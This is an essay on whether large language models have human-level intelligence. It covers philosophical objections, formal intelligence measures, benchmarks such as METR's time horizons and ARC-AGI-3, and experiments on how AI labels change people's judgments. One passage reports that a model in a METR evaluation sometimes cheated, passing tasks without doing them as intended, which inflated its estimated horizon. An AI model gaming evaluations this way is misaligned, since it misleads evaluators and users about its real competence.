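Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that Chen and colleagues mistake good statistical approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself. They point out that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they hadn't seen before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this success doesn't imply that the pigeons could abstract or reason flexibly beyond their training.

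Pigeons that had learned to sort photographs by whether they showed people could also sort new photographs, so they had learned more than a list of pictures. This isn't evidence of flexible reasoning in general, but it would be chauvinism to deny that pigeons have this ability because they don't recognise people as humans do.

Some of their other evidence is stronger. In a study by Loru and colleagues, LLMs often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, whereas the models tended to answer confidently. The problem is that the models' method seems to work badly when evidence is poor, not that it differs from the human one. Someone who looked only at the clear cases would miss this.

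Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical tests on which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. If a model can answer without information that the question is supposed to require, its success is weak evidence that it can use that information. This is a direct reason to raise the estimated chance that a model could succeed without the ability being tested, and the same would be true of a student.

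Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. The estimate is a forecast, and the finding could reflect high costs or bad management as well as the models' limits.

### A known mechanism

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and LLMs as two black boxes. He argues that intelligence is the best available explanation of human behaviour because nobody fully understands how the mind produces it. But engineers built LLMs and know the principle they work on, which is statistical optimisation for predicting the next token. He thinks this is enough to explain what LLMs do. To establish that a system has general intelligence, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for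 its behaviour.

No physical system could meet this condition if its mechanism were fully known. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, people would fail it too, but they wouldn't become less intelligent. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer essay in Italian, rightly stresses that a complex system isn't necessarily mysterious. But a system can be fully explained in terms of its parts and still be intelligent, just as a calculator can still add when we know how its circuits work.

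The known principle also leaves most of how a system works unexplained. Nanda and colleagues knew they had trained their network to predict the right answer to a sum. The network could have done this with a table of memorised answers or with the method with angles, and only further work showed which it had learned. "It predicts the next token" likewise describes what training rewards, not the method a model learns. Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

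Knowledge of how a model learned can still support more specific doubts. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues on his blog, Leiter Reports, that judges often decide cases partly for reasons they don't write down, such as their views on economic policy. LLMs learn from the written opinions, so he expects them to decide cases as law students do, by the official legal reasons alone. One commenter replies that newer training methods let models practise and learn from feedback, so they needn't just copy what judges write. Someone could test Leiter's argument, though not Vannacci's general objection, by asking models to predict new rulings in which the official reasons favour one outcome and the likely unofficial reasons favour another.

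### Origin and the lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because the people who wrote the conversations had done all the thinking.

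The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the same idea against Chen and colleagues in a comment on Daily Nous. He argues that if a big enough lookup table could do any task that involves typing, then intelligence can't consist of doing such tasks. He adds that it isn't bias to treat a person and a computer differently when they give the same answers, because people know that other people have human brains and that engineers built the computer to produce such answers. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but would be right to stop relying on that after learning that many people had been making convincing imitations.

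Block's machine shows that no amount of good conversation logically guarantees intelligence, but it is a very poor explanation of any real system's success. Claude Shannon estimated that each letter of English carries about one bit of information. On that estimate, there are roughly 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, plausible texts of 300 characters, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any table small enough to exist would therefore have no entry for most new questions.

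Maudlin knows the table would be impossibly large. He replies that the example was only meant to make a conceptual point, and that LLMs now prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what the dispute is about.

Maudlin's point about origin is sound, and it fits the earlier example of a student and a model that pass the same exam. But a shopper worried about imitations can cut the fruit open. A machine's origin justifies a lower starting estimate and a harder test, and after that the results should count. When another commenter asks whether any performance could persuade him on its own, Maudlin says no, so he is no longer treating origin as one piece of evidence among others.

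Even a very low initial estimate of the probability that a model has an ability should rise each time the model passes an independent test of it. A sceptic can reasonably reply that the passes may not be independent, because one undiscovered shortcut might work on several tests. That is a reason to look for a test on which the shortcut would fail.

### How new a problem has to be

Johnson describes the "stochastic parrot" objection as the claim that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Unlike an appeal to the known mechanism, this makes a prediction. But a problem can be new in different degrees. The table uses invented numbers and a starting estimate of 0.5:

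| Problems | P(pass given ability) | P(pass by recalling and recombining) | Probability of ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published with solutions | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| New, but of a familiar type | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| New and of an unfamiliar type | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Block's lookup table can explain success only in the first row. The approximation objection and Maudlin's origin-based doubts still have considerable force in the second row, because a model may have learned a routine for that type of problem, but they lose most of that force in the third. The objection about bodies still applies to new spatial or physical problems that models continue to fail, but it gives no reason to discount a success on a new algebra problem. Vannacci's objection is the same in every row, so it survives only because no result could count against it.

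In 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because the Olympiad sets new problems every year, a table of old answers can't explain this performance. But contestants also prepare by studying past problems, so the result belongs somewhere between the second and third rows.

The problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős seem even newer, because many have no known solution. A January 2026 paper on AI solutions to some of them, quoted at Leiter Reports, advises caution. Researchers had announced AI-assisted solutions to four other problems as new, then found them in earlier work. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled another. According to the January paper, the right expert could easily have solved any of the open questions it answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues similarly argue that such results come mainly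 from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques.

An earlier solution matters a great deal if the model could have read it, but otherwise it doesn't make the model's success less real. If recombining known techniques can produce a correct proof that wasn't in the training data, it is a fairly general method, and mathematicians use it too. These solutions don't show that models can invent techniques for problems on which the known ones fail. The assessments date from early 2026, so they can't settle what later systems can do.

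Some commenters at Leiter Reports put the same doubt in statistical terms, arguing that LLMs can interpolate between examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. Another commenter, who has written about these questions with Millière, replies that the distinction is hard to apply to data with very many dimensions. If a system has learned from 100 examples, each with 1,000 independent measurements, a new example has about a 98% chance of falling within the range of those examples on any one measurement, but only about two chances in a billion of doing so on all of them. If falling outside the range on even one measurement counts as extrapolation, almost everything a network does with new data is extrapolation. A sceptic therefore needs to say which new problems a system that only interpolates would fail.

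Even a clear success on an unfamiliar kind of problem is evidence only of the ability that the problem required. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects that "human-level intelligence" is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in Nature may be yes in one sense and no in another. A new proof is good evidence that a model can do mathematics, whatever method it used, but much weaker evidence that the model can judge an unreliable news source.

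## Measuring machines on a human scale

Measuring a system's overall intelligence as a single figure takes more than a proof or an exam result. Someone has to choose the tasks, weight them and decide what counts as a good score. Researchers usually base these choices on people. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to make these choices without reference to any species.

### A measure without people

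Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is any game, puzzle or situation that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The formal measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by how it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far |
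| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit |

An environment has a weight of about one in a thousand if its description is 10 bits long, and about one in a billion if it is 30 bits long. An agent therefore needs to do well in many simple environments to score highly. Deep Blue would score below a crude program that just records which actions have brought rewards, because chess has a tiny weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

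Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person expects 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's argument has a gap, because trying simple explanations first can be sensible even if most of the situations an agent will face are complicated.

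Nobody can calculate the measure exactly. Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. A tester could instead generate random programs, run the agent in the environments they describe, and use each program's length as a stand-in for K. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the measure into a practical test. They describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning a computer can approach the right value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

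The score also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess has a very short description, so Deep Blue's score rises. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accept that agents can change rank as a result, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple. Someone still has to decide which machines count as simple.

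Legg and Hutter call their universal measure of intelligence "in no way anthropocentric". The formula doesn't mention people, but they started from definitions that psychologists had written for human intelligence, and they defend Occam's razor partly because IQ tests reward it. This is a minor fault, since any definition of intelligence has to have some connection with what people mean by the word. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. An employer could therefore learn very little from a system's universal score about whether it could do a person's job.

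### Chollet's case for a human test

The computer scientist François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a useful test of intelligence has to be openly human-centred. No learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, if every problem is equally likely. A claim of general intelligence therefore always concerns some range of problems, and Chollet chooses the range that matters to people. Human intelligence is specialised too. People are very good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route.

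Legg and Hutter avoid the problem with averages by giving simpler environments more weight. This choice is less human-centered than Chollet's, but it still reflects a judgment about which problems matter.

Chollet also separates intelligence from skill. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some of the weights, his formula has this form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)]

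Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after a million. They have the same skill, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent. A fair comparison between people and machines therefore has to control for the knowledge and practice each brings to the test. Chollet's ARC puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and move as wholes, which psychologists think people have from very early in life.

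Legg and Hutter would leave some kinds of efficiency out of the definition of intelligence. They point out that a smaller brain would not make a rat more intelligent than a person if the two could learn and solve problems equally well. But their measure rewards learning from little data, so the disagreement is mainly about computing power and energy. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a test built on one kind of abstract puzzle may measure a talent for those puzzles rather than intelligence.

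### The abilities of an educated adult

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a broader human standard in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score AI in ten areas taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people.

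| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose human abilities because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. The list also suits machines to some extent. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had noted that the theory's broad abilities roughly match the subfields of AI, such as learning, perception and reasoning. They may match only because AI researchers had also organised their field around human abilities.

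*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average. In people, it argues, an extreme weakness in one area usually causes serious problems overall, so strengths elsewhere shouldn't fully make up for it. One alternative is a generalised mean:

score = (average of *sᵢᵖ*)^(1/*p*)

Here *sᵢ* is the share of the points a system earns in area *i*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* penalise weak areas more. GPT-5's score is 57% when *p* is 1, about 49% when *p* is 0.5, and zero as *p* approaches 0, because it got no points for storing memories. The tests can't determine the right value of *p*, because that requires evidence about how much each weakness limits a machine's work. The same weakness may limit a person's work to a quite different degree.

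The theory also reflects how people differ. If nearly everyone has an ability to the same degree, it hardly shows up in correlations between people's scores. Hendrycks and colleagues include some abilities of this kind, but the human data can't show whether they have missed others. The scale also has a ceiling, so a model that can read a thousand books in an hour gets no more points than one that reads as fast as an educated adult. A system could therefore have a low score and still be far beyond any person in some areas.

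Legg and Hutter had already objected to an earlier proposal to give machines human intelligence tests. Such tests rely on the test-taker being more than a collection of programs for answering IQ questions, but a machine could be nothing more. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can keep writing new questions. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, neither Hendrycks and colleagues' definition nor Chollet's makes clear whether doing tasks on request is enough for AGI or a system must also set its own goals.

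### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete, using the time a skilled person would need as the measure of length. In its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR had people with relevant experience do many of its tasks, most of them in software, and estimated the times for others. The shortest took seconds and the longest many hours. AI systems then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted an S-shaped curve to each system's successes and failures:

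P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a task takes people, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. For example, a system with a one-hour horizon might succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, and the curve would then put its success rate on five-hour tasks at 20%. The horizon is measured in human time, so the system may finish a one-hour task in two minutes. It also fails half the tasks of that length, so people can't rely on it for an hour's work.

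METR tested the assumption that longer tasks are harder for machines, which could be human projection. In its 2025 data, the logarithm of the time humans took accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. This is a good reason to use human time as a measure of difficulty for tasks like METR's, but not for all tasks.

Human time can still misstate how hard a task is for a machine. It depends on how many steps the task has, how hard each step is, and how fast people read and type. Someone might need a day to find every difference between two long contracts, which a simple program can do in a second. But people can see at a glance that a chair is blocking a door, which may be harder for a machine. The time also depends on the person. On a small set of its own software problems, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who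 maintained the code. A model's horizon could therefore be several times longer or shorter depending on whose time METR uses.

Horizon estimates can also depend on how cheating is counted. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

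The difference is so large partly because the curve is nearly flat for a model that does well on most of the tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. A curve through these two points gives a horizon of about 11 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the 16-hour success rate to 65%, the horizon rises to about 150 hours, although no task was longer than 16 hours. METR had warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 270-hour figure is mostly extrapolation.

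Counting cheating as failure is better for estimating how often the model will do the work it is given. But it may understate the model's competence, since a student who copies an answer might have been able to work it out. To find out, evaluators can close the loophole and run the task again.

### Playing an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's benchmarks, compares people and machines by how many moves they need to learn a new game. The ARC Prize Foundation describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, but no instructions, and so has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score for each level is:

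level score = (actions the human baseline needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

The benchmark scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the number the AI takes, capping that ratio at 1.15, and squaring it. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

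In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on its harness. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define a harness as the code around a model that controls how it is called, including what information it receives and which tools it can use. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

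| Model | Standard harness | With earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The figures for Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the improvement between the models. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. It also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. Many of Astra's failures in the Standard harness therefore probably came from losing earlier work, not from failing to work out the games.

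The 99.9% figure is fairer for a comparison with people. The people who played these games could remember what they had just thought, so matched conditions should allow the model to do so too. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same help.

A harness can also give a model too much help. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University built using some of the public games, and zero without it. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. Chollet told The Decoder that harnesses made for the benchmark are not allowed, but that general-purpose settings available to all of a company's API users are fair. By that standard, preserving a model's reasoning is acceptable if any API user can do it.

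Even the fairer figure is easy to misread. The claim that people "can solve 100%" of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person would probably fail some of them. The human baseline for each level comes from a player near the middle of those who completed it, so a score near 100% means playing about as efficiently as that player, which is a higher standard than the average person meets.

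The Foundation had set the standard even higher at first. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline at launch was the performance of the second-best of the ten players. In the April version of the paper, with the new baseline and other changes to the scoring, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% to 0.50%.

Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* puts its average saving at 51.7%. The benchmark counts only moves in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between them. But the run with the adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the Foundation paid its human players at most about $21 a game. The difference in cost matters because the benchmark tests efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems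 with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

Practice could also make the comparison unfair. The Foundation believes that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in its first two benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the right colour for each number in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The Foundation keeps most of the new games private and tries to make them unlike the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder. But if a developer trained a model on thousands of similar games, the test would compare that model with people who were new to them.

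In a statement published by OpenAI, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The Foundation also says that a near-perfect score doesn't prove a system is AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agrees that the result is impressive and thinks the key question is how robust the ability is.

### Methods from research on infants and animals

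In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers in the letter-string dispute, describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. She suggests a different way to study it, adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. Babies and animals can't explain how they reached an answer, so psychologists change one feature of a situation at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

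Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans did well only when he could see someone who knew the answer, because he was responding to that person's tiny, unintentional movements. More sums of the same kind would not have revealed this, because Hans could have answered them the same way.

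Research on infants has had similar problems. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies preferred a shape that helped another shape up a hill to one that pushed it down. Damian Scarf and colleagues later noticed that the climbing shape bounced at the top after being helped. When they varied the bouncing, babies preferred whichever shape was paired with bouncing. Hamlin's team disputed this explanation, but both sides could test it with new scenes.

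Researchers could treat Astra in the same way. ARC Prize found that it recorded a game's rules as compact logical statements in its own shorthand. An experimenter could let it learn a game, then change one rule. If Astra had learned the rules separately, it should correct that one and keep the rest. If it had instead learned a sequence of moves that happened to work, it would have to start again. The experimenter could interpret the result without knowing how many moves a person would need.

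## The same work under a human or a machine label

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by changing one feature of the situation at a time, and researchers can use the same method to test people who judge machines. In a label experiment, everyone judges the same material, but the researchers tell some people that a human produced it and others that a machine did. If the researchers assign the labels at random, any reliable difference in the ratings comes from the label.

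An ordinary comparison of human and AI work mixes the effect of the label with differences in the work itself. Porter and Machery separated them in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They had 696 people rate ten poems on 14 qualities, from rhythm to meaning. Five poems were by poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the style of other poets. One group was told that a named poet had written each poem, another was told that an AI had, and a third was told nothing about the author.

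| Comparison | Difference in overall quality (seven-point scale) | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Same poems, human label minus AI label | +0.81 | 0.51 |
| Human poems minus AI poems | −1.05 | −0.67 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

The readers preferred the AI's poems, but rated any poem lower if they thought an AI had written it. If the two effects add up, honest labels would have left the AI's poems only about a quarter of a point ahead. A researcher who used only honest labels would have seen that small lead but not the two opposing effects behind it.

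The human label also named a famous poet, so part of the 0.81 points may be due to Shakespeare's reputation. The ratings don't settle how good the poems are. Readers in Porter and Machery's other experiment liked the poems, but about 90% of those readers said they read poetry a few times a year at most. Their approval doesn't refute Davis (2024), who reaches the opposite verdict in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. The label effect doesn't depend on who is right, because it is measured by comparing ratings of the same poem under different labels.

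### Pictures

In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people 30 AI-generated pictures. For each person, a computer randomly labelled each picture as human-created or AI-created. People gave higher ratings to pictures with the human label, but the size of the gap depended on which question they were answering.

| Rating | Advantage of the human label (*d*) |
|---|---|
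| How much they liked it | 0.17 |
| How beautiful it was | 0.22 |
| How profound it was | 0.47 |
| How much money it was worth | 0.61 |

The label therefore mattered least for the ratings that depend most on how a picture looks. But every participant saw both labels and had to confirm the label of each picture, so some probably guessed the study's purpose. If they thought they were supposed to value AI art less, the measured gaps may be larger than the label's real effect.

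In a second study, 148 people also rated how much effort seemed to have gone into each picture and how easily they could imagine a story in it, among other things. When Bellaiche and colleagues compared pictures with similar ratings on these questions, the human label no longer had a general advantage, and people liked a picture slightly more with the AI label unless they had given it the top rating for effort.

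This suggests that people like a picture more under a human label largely because the label makes them see more effort and meaning in it. It isn't proof, because the label also affects the effort ratings. An AI-labelled picture that seems to have taken as much effort as a human-labelled one may be a better picture, and people may like it more for that reason.

In *Defending humankind* (2023), Millet and colleagues reported four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants judged the same artwork less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The effect was stronger among people who believe that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues conclude that people rate AI art lower to protect a worldview in which creativity belongs to humans.

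Someone who believes that machines can't be creative will conclude that a machine's picture isn't creative, whether or not she feels threatened by AI. If her belief is false or poorly supported, her judgment is biased, but not necessarily because she feels threatened. To test whether feeling threatened contributes to the bias, researchers would have to make people feel more or less threatened by AI without changing what they believe about creativity.

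### Without a label

In *Beauty is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied what people believe about a work when nobody tells them who made it, which label experiments can't show. They used data from an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. More than 11,000 readers tried to tell which of 50 pictures were AI-generated, and the median reader got 60% right. Most of the readers also named a favourite.

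In a survey of one blog's readers, respondents thought a human had made their favourite picture 76.6% of the time. Respondents with a different favourite thought a human had made those same pictures 54.6% of the time. The gap was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones. Among the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and four in five of those thought it was human work. The pictures were selected to exclude obvious defects, and the blog's readers aren't typical of the public. But the respondents who disliked AI art and still chose an AI-made favourite can't have disliked it only because of how it looks.

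The cause of the association is less clear. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they enjoy it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also reanalysed the answers of 230 of Porter and Machery's readers, who had rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point for quality went with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of a "human" guess, although the better-liked poems were more often the AI's. Asking for the rating first doesn't show which caused the other, since a reader can start to suspect who wrote a poem halfway through it. In a label experiment the researchers assign the belief, so at least the direction of the effect is known.

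### Comfort

In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both who wrote a message and who it was said to be from. People who had described a difficult situation felt more heard after a reply written by an AI than after one written by another person, but they felt less heard if they thought the reply came from an AI. As with the poems, the AI did better at the task, but the AI label reduced the benefit.

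*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote every reply. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human. This effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants felt less supported when they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

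That pattern makes some sense. "You sound angry that your brother never called" can be right or wrong no matter who writes it. But "I feel for you" is a claim about the sender, and a reader who thinks no one felt anything has reason to take less comfort in it.

### Advice and forecasts

People sometimes mark machines down, but not always. The best-known evidence that they do comes from "Algorithm Aversion" (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which introduced the term. Participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model at work were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat the person. The study shows how people react to seeing a machine make mistakes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the model and the person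 made different forecasts.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received a number as advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

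In one experiment, about 200 people gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when the same advice came from other people. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who first guesses 150 pounds and is then advised 170 settles on 159.

The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail, and many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also chose the model when they hadn't seen its forecasts. People seem to start with high expectations of a machine and lower them sharply once it errs. Someone who expected near-perfection is right to lower her expectations somewhat after a large error, but that doesn't justify betting on a person she has just watched do worse than the machine.

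Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a date, than for tasks that seem objective, such as analysing data. Describing a task as more objective made people more willing to use an algorithm for it. *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* describes a similar result from Agudo and Matute, in which an algorithm's open recommendations changed people's voting preferences but not their dating preferences. The algorithm could still influence dating preferences covertly, by showing some candidates more often, so people resisted its dating advice only when they could recognise it as advice.

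Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile these results in a meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, which combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the task requires attention to someone's individual circumstances. People favoured AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and favoured humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50).

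This explains why people might welcome an algorithm for guessing weights but not for comforting the bereaved. The studies compared also differ in other ways, however, so the comparison can't establish that these two conditions cause the preferences. People can also misjudge what an algorithm can do. If someone turns down a good medical algorithm because she underestimates it, the theory would predict her choice, but that wouldn't make the choice sensible.

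### Bargaining with people labelled as AI

A label can also change how people treat a partner. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) analysed data from 2,234 people in the United States who played a bargaining game in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had to divide 12 points. Any two players could settle the division by holding the same proposal for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round and lost all its value over two minutes.

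The screen marked each opponent as Human or AI, but every player was human. Nobody knew which label their own position carried, so players couldn't have bargained differently because of it, except by reacting to how the others treated them. In groups with both labels, the results were:

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Share of rounds in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
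| Average earnings when in the agreement | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players with the AI label earned about 18% less than those with the human label (*d* = 0.44). They joined fewer agreements, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they did join. The difference was already present in the first proposals, where human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. Even when all three players accepted a division, those with the AI label got less.

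People might be kinder to an AI that acts for someone, so in half the conditions the instructions said that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The earnings gap was £0.148 with these instructions and £0.160 when the AI supposedly acted for itself. This is little evidence that delegation narrows the gap, but the estimate is imprecise, and delegation could have cut the gap by about half.

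The players may have had a strategic reason for their low offers, such as a belief that an AI would accept less. Ten rounds against real people should have corrected that belief if it was mistaken, yet neither the earnings gap nor the gap in first offers clearly changed. This is evidence against a simple mistake about how AI bargains, but it isn't decisive, because the low offers could have made the belief true. A player who keeps getting low offers while the points lose value has good reason to accept one.

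About 9% of participants said they had doubted that the "AI" players were AI, which probably made the measured effect slightly smaller. Nearly a third of those who joined a group weren't in the analysis, which adds some uncertainty because Godazgar and colleagues can't say whether more people dropped out under one label than the other.

Making low offers to an AI can benefit the person who makes them, but in another experiment people's reaction to the label hurt themselves as well. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers told some players the truth about whether their partner was a human or a bot, and lied to others. Bots were better than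 humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing a bot.

### Dislike, a human bonus or an inference

A gap between two labels has at least three possible explanations. People may dislike machines and mark their work down. They may have nothing against machines but give extra credit to humans. Or they may use the label as evidence of something else they care about, such as effort, intention or reliability. An experiment with only a human and a machine label, such as Bellaiche and colleagues', can't show whether the gap is a penalty or a bonus. The earnings gap in the bargaining game can't show this either, because each point one player gains is lost by another.

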